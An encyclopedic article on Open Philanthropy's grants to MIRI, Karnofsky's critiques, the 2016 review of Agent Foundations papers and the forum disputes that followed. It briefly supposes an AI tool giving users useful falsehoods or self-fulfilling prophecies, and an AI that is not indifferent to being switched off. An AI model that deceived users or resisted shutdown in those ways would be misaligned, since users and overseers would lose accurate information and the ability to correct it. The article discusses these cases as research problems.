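# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the disputes over them

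## The funder, the institute and its research before 2016

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The field's central problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend, especially when it is more capable than they are. Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.8 million, while publicly expressing doubts about the value of its research. Both sides and onlookers have since argued about whether Open Philanthropy judged MIRI well and whether money was what the field lacked.

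### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. GiveWell looked for charities with proven, cost-effective programmes that could absorb more money. In September 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, which would consider any cause. GiveWell Labs later became the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

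Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to rely on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. His own view of MIRI, which he first formed in 2007, therefore mattered a good deal to what followed.

### MIRI from 2000 to 2012

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a system whose goals fit with human values. In 2001 the institute began work on Flare, a programming language to help build such a system, but cancelled it in 2003.

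After that, the institute mostly built an audience. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations that winter. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on rationality, called the Sequences, and in 2009 started the forum LessWrong, which became a main source of recruits. In explaining its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy credited the institute with writing about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did.

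### Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the replies

Karnofsky's first short verdict, published by GiveWell (2010), was that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. Karnofsky (2011) then interviewed its staff, who told him about, among other things, a plan to convene experts on the literature about diet and nutrition. On 11 May 2012 he posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)" on LessWrong, explaining at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

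He made three objections to the institute's argument. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI with a goal the institute believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the safety proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because the proof might contain an error, its formal definition of safety might miss something, or the AI might have a flawed model of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one could not be tested before the AI was actually run.

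His second objection, which became the best known, was that the institute had assumed advanced AI would be an "agent" rather than a "tool". An agent, in his terms, is a program that calculates which action would best serve some goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software can run as a tool, that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent, and that it could help people work out how to build a safe agent later. If he was right, the institute's work was steering people towards the more dangerous design. He had developed the idea the year before in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a major donor to the institute. GiveWell (2011) published the exchange.

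The third objection was that the scenario required too many things to go a particular way. Specialised AI might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nearly meaningless.

He also doubted the organisation. He thought it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, set itself no tests that it could clearly fail, and had supporters who claimed superior rationality with little evidence. Its stated purpose was to develop Friendly AI, but its staff spent most of their time on other things. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Some supporters argued that, given the stakes, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected that argument and noted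 that the institute's leading figures did too. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund and wait.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, read a draft and accepted much of it, especially the part about past incompetence. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he conceded that the endorsements were weak and said the institute had hardly tried to get any. He explained that it had put building a movement ahead of research because it had neither the few million dollars a year that a research team would need nor a supply of able mathematicians who cared about the problem. Two former employees had committed the theft. The institute had won judgments against both and tightened its controls, and it was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its books.

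Yudkowsky (2012) answered the tool argument in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, claiming that a tool seems safe only as long as it is described in English. A planner that must explain its plans needs a model of its user and some criterion for choosing among explanations. If the criterion is that the user ends up with accurate beliefs, a self-fulfilling prophecy scores well, since a patient who hears that death is certain may give up and die. A useful falsehood scores well if the criterion is a good outcome. People also cannot check every suggestion. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, they may be unable to verify how the protein folds. Designing a safe tool would thus take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, and the institute existed to gather that expertise. He added that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other founders of the field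 had not thought of tools as the obvious answer either, and that plenty of software, from engine controls to high-frequency trading, acts without human approval.

The reply argues well that "just make suggestions" is harder than it sounds, but it is weaker as a defence of the institute. Karnofsky answered that if the institute's mission was as broad as gathering experts on the whole problem, donors had less to measure it by and should demand a more impressive organisation. This disagreement about what counts as evidence when an institute's work has no near-term test lasted longer than the one about tools.

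### The turn to research

In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit from the institute. The institute took its present name on 30 January 2013, and in April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. It had held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012 and held three more by September 2013. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that autumn that Paul Christiano, later one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was still developing the first workshop's result, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Two other future advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, joined Karnofsky in meeting with MIRI that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

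Nate Soares succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015. That year MIRI spent $1.65 million and took in $1.6 million. By 2016 its budget was about $2 million, and it held $2.4–2.6 million in reserve, a little over a year's spending. Soares told Open Philanthropy that if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising.

### How AI risk became a focus area

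Karnofsky changed his mind over the same years, as he described in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic must have experts, and that if those experts ignored MIRI, they probably had good counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. The tool argument was his guess at what those counterarguments were.

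Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in machine learning. Most of their colleagues seemed to have no counterargument, either because they had not thought about the matter or because they feared looking unserious. GiveWell Labs began a preliminary investigation in January 2014. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very close to MIRI's. The book drew wide and favourable attention, although he had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that alignment was a real problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used the tool argument. Reports from a safety conference that the non-profit Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about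 these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

He had also become less sure about building AI as tools rather than agents. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, looked as if it might make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it hard to see how a program reached its answer. He thought MIRI was better run than before.

Karnofsky said his social circle had also changed, which he considered a minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led the investigation for the 2016 grant.

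Open Philanthropy chose causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were. Karnofsky worried for a time that the new attention had made AI risk less neglected. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund a research competition run by the Future of Life Institute and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. In 2016 Karnofsky announced, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, that Open Philanthropy would make a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on any other focus area, though it would not necessarily spend the most money on it. He had been won over to the cause and partly to MIRI, but Open Philanthropy had not yet examined MIRI's new mathematics in depth.

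### Two problems in Agent Foundations

In its mathematical programme, called Agent Foundations, MIRI studied how an ideal reasoner should think, decide and trust itself. Each piece of work that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 belonged to one part of the programme, highly reliable agent design, and addressed one of two problems.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic settles but that nobody can compute in practice. One example is the digit of pi at decimal place 10<sup>100</sup>. Of the ten statements "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on up to 9, one follows from the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, and the other nine contradict them. The usual rules of probability assign 1 to anything that follows from what a person accepts and 0 to anything that contradicts it, so the true statement should get 1 and the others 0. But nobody can do the calculation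 that would show which statement is true. A sensible person therefore gives each statement a probability of 1/10, because exactly one is true, so the probabilities must sum to 1, and the known digits of pi give no reason to favour any of them.

One of the funder's advisers objected that, among distributions over statements, only "coherent" ones require a probability of 0 or 1, and that MIRI's paper seemed to cite work that does not require this. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, granted the point and explained that he had meant distributions that respect the logical relations between sentences. He added that one could give "φ" and "not φ" unrelated probabilities, but then the names would be mere labels and the probabilities would not help in reasoning about φ. A reasoner that obeyed all the usual rules would know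 every logical consequence of its beliefs, so some of the rules have to be relaxed, and it is difficult to choose which.

The answer of 1/10 draws on two abilities: respecting the logical links between statements (only one digit can be right) and learning from patterns (the digits seen so far look evenly spread). Two MIRI papers from 2016 gave a method for each, but the simple versions did not fit together. MIRI later developed logical induction while trying to combine them.

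The second problem is self-reference. Suppose a program, A, takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. A can hand over control to a faster successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can work out that B will do only what T proves safe. But to approve B, A has to infer "this is safe" from "T proves that this is safe" for actions it cannot foresee. It needs a proof, within T, that whatever T proves is true.

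No such proof is available. For the false statement 0 = 1, the principle becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this means that T never proves it, which is equivalent to T being consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later proved a more restrictive theorem, that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that T already proves. A could then vouch for B's conclusions only case by case, where A's own axioms already yield them, so there would be little point in delegating.

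A can avoid this problem by using stronger axioms: T plus the assumption that T is trustworthy. It can then approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor can only approve one that uses something weaker than T, and a program that starts with a hundred layers of trust runs out after a hundred generations. When a reviewer suggested stacking layers this way, Soares replied that it helped "in a sense" but treated a symptom. MIRI wanted to know what separates reliable self-reference from the kind that breaks down. People more or less trust their own reasoning without running into the problem Gödel identified.

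MIRI did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers, and Soares wrote that practical systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He defended the theory by arguing that any general intelligence will have to reason about things it lacks the time to deduce, including the behaviour of programs and of itself. He considered logic the best tool mathematics has for stating a claim such as "this program outputs 7". Real systems would use rules of thumb, but he argued that if the ideal method would fail, a rule of thumb that approximates it will probably fail too. MIRI therefore asked how to design an aligned system given a computer the size of Jupiter, and worked on the problems that remained unsolved even then.

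The argument depends on the premise that a working reasoner must approximate some ideal that people can write down, which not all of the funder's advisers accepted. Soares attributed the disagreement to other differences. He thought that without a principled understanding of how the AI reasons, alignment would be harder than the advisers expected, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. He admitted that the choice of problems relied on mathematical intuition, which had been very hard to convey in conversation. He hoped outsiders would find the choice easier to judge once MIRI had a record of solving such problems or failing to.

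## The 2016 review and the $500,000 grant

MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, and few people were clearly qualified to assess its mathematics. Open Philanthropy therefore set up its own review in 2016 and published a long account of its conclusions.

### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. One, the finished paper "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", was on self-reference. The other four were on logical uncertainty: the finished papers "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"; "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy; and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what one more hire would add. It also wanted to avoid older papers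 on which Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked.

Each paper received reviews from two of the four advisers. At the time, Christiano was at UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christopher Olah at Google Brain and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. None of these outside reviewers saw MIRI's work on logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and each wrote a review.

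Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two groups different questions. He asked the outsiders whether the arguments were sound, how new and how difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He asked only the advisers how far each result advanced MIRI's own programme and how much AI risk would fall if more work of that kind were done. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

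Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews, without names, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). All nine concern the three finished papers. Outsiders wrote five of them and advisers wrote four. Three of the four advisers had agreed to publication, and two of the six reviews that advisers wrote on those papers were left out. Open Philanthropy also withheld the reviews of Kosoy's draft and of logical induction. Outsiders therefore could not check its judgement of logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work.

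### The paper on self-reference

HOL is a formal logic used in proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a model of HOL inside HOL and found a way for the outer system to accept what the inner one proves, under a slightly stronger assumption. If the inner system can prove a statement by assuming that there are n inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist, the outer system can accept the statement by assuming n + 1. A program that starts with a large enough n could therefore approve a successor, which could approve another, and so on for any number of successors fixed in advance.

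The outside reviewer called this "an important milestone" and knew of no earlier system that could do it in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. The reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program. Soares agreed and wrote that Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but that it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work.

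Both advisers saw merit in the paper but doubted that AI systems would run into the problem. One expected such systems to use logic when it was useful without basing all their reasoning on proofs, and wrote that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue". If it were an issue, the adviser thought, advanced AI would probably take much longer to arrive, so the work would be less urgent. The other adviser thought that a system could learn to trust its own reasoning from the same kinds of evidence that people use, but wrote that anyone who thought the answer was obvious had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. This adviser rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research, a milder verdict than Open Philanthropy reached on the whole programme.

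### The papers on logical uncertainty

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) announced the other two papers and called them "perhaps our most significant results from the past year". One deals with respecting the logical links between statements and the other with learning from frequencies.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) is about algorithms that give every mathematical statement a probability and revise it as they run. Researchers already knew how to make the final probabilities respect logic, but that does little to constrain the probabilities along the way. *Inductive Coherence* adds the requirement that if a reasonably fast program could spot a pattern in what is provable, the algorithm must begin to exploit the pattern "not much later". For example, given a series of slow programs, the algorithm should learn to give the statements "it outputs an odd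 number" and "it outputs an even number" probabilities that sum to at most 1 for each program, even before it can run the programs.

One outside reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in n, the number that determines how far the revision has gone. A running time of 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>, for example, means about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. Anyone using the algorithm would have to stop early, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could work out how far the probability still was from its final value. On the related question of safety, an adviser said that the algorithm may be certain of something it has not proved, provided that more computing would eventually correct it. The adviser added that a system that missed some patterns could be perfectly safe if it was suitably unsure. The adviser preferred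 research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are.

Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm, and that the best-known ideal for prediction, Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed. He wrote that, by comparison, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. He agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. His reply addresses the complaint about speed better than the one about safety, because a system based on a computable ideal can still be confidently wrong when it has to act. He also conceded the other outside reviewer's complaint that the paper lacked natural examples in which the new method did better than older ones.

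The paper on frequencies, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), treats delayed feedback as a problem in online learning, the study of programs that predict a sequence while they learn from it. A program that predicts ever more distant digits of pi, for example, has to wait longer and longer to find out whether it was right. An online learning program typically consults several forecasters and favours those with the smallest total error.

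Long delays can make that method fail. Suppose forecasters must predict a fair coin once, then another coin ten times before they see how it landed, then another a hundred times, and so on. An honest forecaster always says 50%, which is the best forecast and has a squared-error penalty of 0.25 per prediction. A "gambler" who is always certain of heads has a penalty of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. The latest coin accounts for more than nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so heads brings the gambler's average penalty below 0.1, ahead of the honest forecaster. Tails puts the gambler far behind again, so the ranking never settles.

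Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm called EvOp. It compares forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one is known, so a gambler no longer gets credit thousands of times for one lucky guess about a coin. If some forecaster in the set always gives the best possible probabilities, EvOp's predictions converge on that forecaster's, though this may take an extremely long time. The three wrote that calling their bounds on that time "weak" was an understatement, and that EvOp was not a practical algorithm.

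Both outside reviewers had a low opinion of the paper. One wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct proof. In a discussion of its autumn fundraiser, MIRI (2016) said that finishing the proof had taken less than a week. An adviser objected that the paper skips the hard part of logical uncertainty by in effect assuming that a forecaster who does well on short computations will also do well on long ones.

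The reviewer who gave the longer estimate also found gaps in the proof. The argument requires an optimal forecaster's errors to average out, given what it knew when it made each prediction. One definition, however, used the length of the whole series of comparisons, which depends on later events. Elsewhere the proof applied a bound that holds for a fixed number to a number that varied by chance. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, posted clarifications, and MIRI revised the paper. The revised proof handles each possible number of comparisons separately and adds up the probabilities, much as the reviewer had suggested.

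Soares had the stronger argument in another exchange. The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which weights forecasters by their past errors. Soares replied that the coin example was designed to make that method fail. Whenever the latest coin had landed heads, the method would put nearly all its weight on the gambler and assign a probability of almost 1 to heads on the next fair coin. He wrote that the result was small but less trivial than the reviewer had recognised.

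He did not claim much for either paper alone, and said he agreed with nearly all of the "day or two" review. MIRI was interested in the clash between the two methods, which had led it to logical induction. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" had also found this the more promising part. MIRI later published the combined method in *Logical Induction* (2016), but the outside reviewers had to judge the two papers without it.

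### What MIRI had expected

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how the reviewers would respond. Soares gave probabilities that outsiders would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers. The reviewers did not use those labels, so his predictions can be compared only roughly with their reviews.

| Paper | Bad / "meh" / good | What the reviewers wrote |
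| --- | --- | --- |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | The one outside reviewer praised the result and the writing |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | One outsider did not find it particularly interesting, and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | One outsider found gaps in the proof, and the other thought it added very little |
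| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Unpublished; Open Philanthropy called the reviews "very mixed" |

Soares also correctly predicted some of the criticisms. He expected reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to doubt that the mathematics was hard and to wonder what it was for, and reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" to complain that it ignored standard simplifications. He wrongly expected most outsiders not to understand the HOL paper. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

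Eliezer Yudkowsky also sent comments in advance, and argued that difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. He thought progress in AI safety at this stage mostly meant seeing a problem clearly. For example, people joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. He considered it an advance to realise that nobody knows how to design an AI that is indifferent to being switched off, and a further advance to solve that problem in theory, long before anyone has a method that works in practice. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such an AI failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress. He expected the ideas that eventually proved useful to have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would, he expected, think "Oh I could have thought of that." He wrote that MIRI was "flailing around" where its current solution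 looked hard.

If Yudkowsky was right, the fact that a student could have derived a paper's results in two days is only weak evidence against the paper. But a student could also derive the results of a merely easy paper that quickly, and Yudkowsky gave outsiders no quick way to tell whether a paper was merely easy. His argument also doesn't address the reviewers who doubted that the results were significant, which Beckstead had asked about separately from difficulty.

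Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI had expected the reviewers to be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked time for longer discussions. If MIRI was right, poor reviews were weak evidence that it had made little progress. Open Philanthropy answered that it saw no compelling alternative beyond the conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers. The HOL review also suggests that an outsider with the right background could sometimes appreciate MIRI's work without those discussions.

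### The disagreement about alignment

Soares attributed most of the dispute to his greater pessimism about aligning AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. MIRI explained this pessimism in its fundraising appeal that autumn, arguing that only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human AI could be aligned. It said an additional researcher would be most useful in helping to ensure that the first such systems used one of those designs, which would probably require more principled theory than machine learning offered at the time. Soares had in mind a change as large as the move from expert systems, which follow rules that people write, to deep learning.

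One adviser had seen the same dispute as a choice between trying very hard to give a system the right set of possible models of the world, as the adviser thought MIRI did, and assuming that the designers had got something wrong and making the system robust to the mistake. The adviser preferred the second approach, but still thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's and accepted that methods with better theory behind them were likely to be safer.

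The advisers generally did not believe that solving the research problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI could answer that this scenario was the dangerous one, and that the danger was the reason to look for another kind of AI. A funder who accepted that answer would have to believe that a small institute could change the direction of a large field, and the papers under review offered little evidence on that.

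### The decision

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the programme had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might support. It considered the second judgement particularly tentative. Apart from the HOL paper, reviewers had generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking with the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared all the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more in that time.

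Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and thought this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. It mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff, without giving details, and worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and almost no practical experience of machine learning.

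Open Philanthropy decided to give money anyway, partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, perhaps because he understood it better. If the research was more valuable than it looked, a grant could do a great deal of good, since traditional funders were unlikely to support it. MIRI might also bring more people into a small field, where its unusual pessimism about standard methods could be useful. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second research programme, closer to machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might eventually rate more highly.

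Some of the reasons for the grant had little to do with the research under review. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early writing on alignment. MIRI had also helped start two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Its senior staff had put far more time into the review than charities usually spent on GiveWell's investigations, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them for that.

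Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure, probably with a two-year commitment, would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 for one year as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to give similar sums to stronger academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest, but said that MIRI's research alone was not worth as much as theirs. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records that the grant was awarded in August for general support, so MIRI could spend it on the programme that Open Philanthropy doubted.

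MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had ever received and described the reviews as "generally negative". It considered most of the criticisms reasonable, but because of logical induction it remained more confident than the reviewers that the two earlier papers were steps in the right direction. It wrote that if the reviewers had not seen this, its explanations might be weak, or the importance of the results might be hard to judge from the papers alone.

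Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, because its main questions would take longer to answer and steady support would help MIRI plan. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew again then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning programme, or some other new benefit.

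## The argument over the review and the larger grants, late 2016 to 2020

MIRI held its yearly fundraiser from 16 September to 31 October 2016, soon after the grant. It made its case for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible. Some of them had read Open Philanthropy's review closely.

### The dispute on the forum

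Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the forum, told Rob Bensinger of MIRI that the review was more damaging than MIRI acknowledged. He took the review to mean that Open Philanthropy thought the research was unimpressive and would probably do little to reduce AI risk. He was more worried by the criticism of the research's quality, because he could see the value of trying unusual approaches to such an obscure problem. He thought the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was harsh, but he considered the grant a weak endorsement because Open Philanthropy had justified it largely by things other than the research.

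Soares replied that the low opinion of MIRI's technical work came mainly from the two papers on logical uncertainty, whose results were easy to get once someone looked for them. He was impressed by an earlier insight from Scott Garrabrant, the papers' main author. Garrabrant had seen that a reasoner needs both to respect logical links and to learn from frequencies, and that the obvious way of getting either ability rules out the other. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to get from that insight to a proof.

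Lewis thought this made the choice of papers a surprising error. Outsiders already doubted MIRI's technical quality, so he thought it should have sent its best work by academic standards. He also found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. If MIRI could not convince Dewey after 100 hours, Lewis saw little hope that it would convince the wider field. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably.

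Soares called the episode an honest miscommunication. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and MIRI had named the conflict between the two methods, using the two papers only as illustrations. When Soares warned that outsiders would not be impressed, Open Philanthropy took him to mean that the outside reviews would reveal little. He had meant that the advisers could learn little about MIRI's ability from the papers themselves and would need to discuss the details with MIRI.

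He also said that MIRI had sent a more publishable paper, on the "grain of truth" problem, which Open Philanthropy left out because it did not meet other criteria. The problem concerns players who learn about one another during a game. Each must start by giving at least some probability to the strategies the others are actually using, which is difficult when the others are also reasoning about that player. A leading conference had accepted the paper. Its omission weakens the charge that MIRI chose badly, but a better paper would not have answered the advisers' doubts about whether this kind of mathematics mattered for safety.

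That winter Owen Cotton-Barratt, who knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics, explained on the forum why he was giving to MIRI. He called the graduate student comparison "bemusingly unfair", arguing that framing a new problem is harder than filling in the details of an established field. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers, replied that the reviewers had cared about framing too, and quoted outside reviews that questioned whether MIRI's definitions suited its problems. Cotton-Barratt accepted this. He thought the remaining difference was that he, unlike Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt when it could not explain the value of its work. He donated partly because other approaches to AI safety were short of people rather than money, while MIRI had just missed its fundraising target. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy,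 also gave to MIRI that year and said his reasons were strikingly similar.

### The grant and the 2016 fundraiser

Four days before the fundraiser closed, it had raised about $384,000, which Soares put at 35–60% of what he would have expected from earlier years. He said Open Philanthropy had expected its $500,000 grant to raise MIRI's 2016 income from $1.6–2 million to $2.1–2.5 million, but MIRI had so far received only about $1.02 million from everyone else. Soares said he would be concerned if donors now expected Open Philanthropy to take care of MIRI, or thought Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less. Lewis suggested that donors might instead have become less enthusiastic after reading the review.

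The fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its basic target, and later gifts closed the gap by 22 December. These figures cannot establish which explanation was right. The fall from 2015 also looks larger than it was, because MIRI held two fundraisers in 2015 and only one in 2016. But if the grant did drive other donors away, it added less than $500,000 to MIRI's budget.

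### Dewey's case against the mathematics

Soares admitted on the forum that he had explained MIRI's thinking badly to Dewey. He had let their talks dwell on the specific failure that solving each problem would prevent, and later a draft of Dewey's showed how much they had misunderstood each other. Dewey published his own view the next year, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017).

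He first gave the best version he could of MIRI's argument, which was that once some AI systems are powerful enough, people will be unable to correct them. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they need the account first. Soares amended the last step in a comment. He expected most serious flaws to produce a system that did not work, or one so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He was worried about a small early choice that makes a system very hard to align later. He compared it to the decision in the early 1970s that the C programming language would mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes.

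Dewey tentatively gave the mathematics a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or avoid a problem in it. The closest existing work was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a decision-maker with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but that was a much smaller benefit than MIRI hoped for.

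He lowered the figure to about 20% because so few AI researchers championed the work. He considered whether MIRI's isolation and unusual style could explain that, as he believed they explained why few philosophers championed its decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance. But he knew of a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory, and he based his own opinion mainly on theirs. He knew of no comparable group for the mathematics.

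The last reduction, to about 10%, came from a rival approach based largely on Christiano's ideas. Researchers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Even a crude model of people would be enough for the system to recognize that they do not want to be killed, and it could check with them when it was unsure. If this worked, there would be little need for MIRI's mathematics.

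Dewey still thought it would be wrong to go as low as 1%, because he respected MIRI's researchers and they were much more optimistic. He wanted Open Philanthropy to fund enough of the work to find out whether it mattered. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Several commenters disputed Dewey's reasoning. One, Eli, wrote that if a line of research had a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing extinction, everyone available should work on it. Another thought Good Ventures should fund every decent AI safety project, because it had so much money and good projects were so scarce. Dewey had argued that other research did more to draw machine learning experts into the field, which is a good reason to prefer that research when money is short but a weaker one for a funder that can afford both.

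Kaj Sotala questioned whether the mathematics had to describe a whole system, and drew an analogy with programs in which several processes change the same data. Such processes can corrupt the data or wait for one another forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state rules such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it", and check the design against them. The rules are useful even though they cover only part of the program. The analogy answers Dewey's demand for a complete description, but not his complaint that nobody had yet used MIRI's theory in this way.

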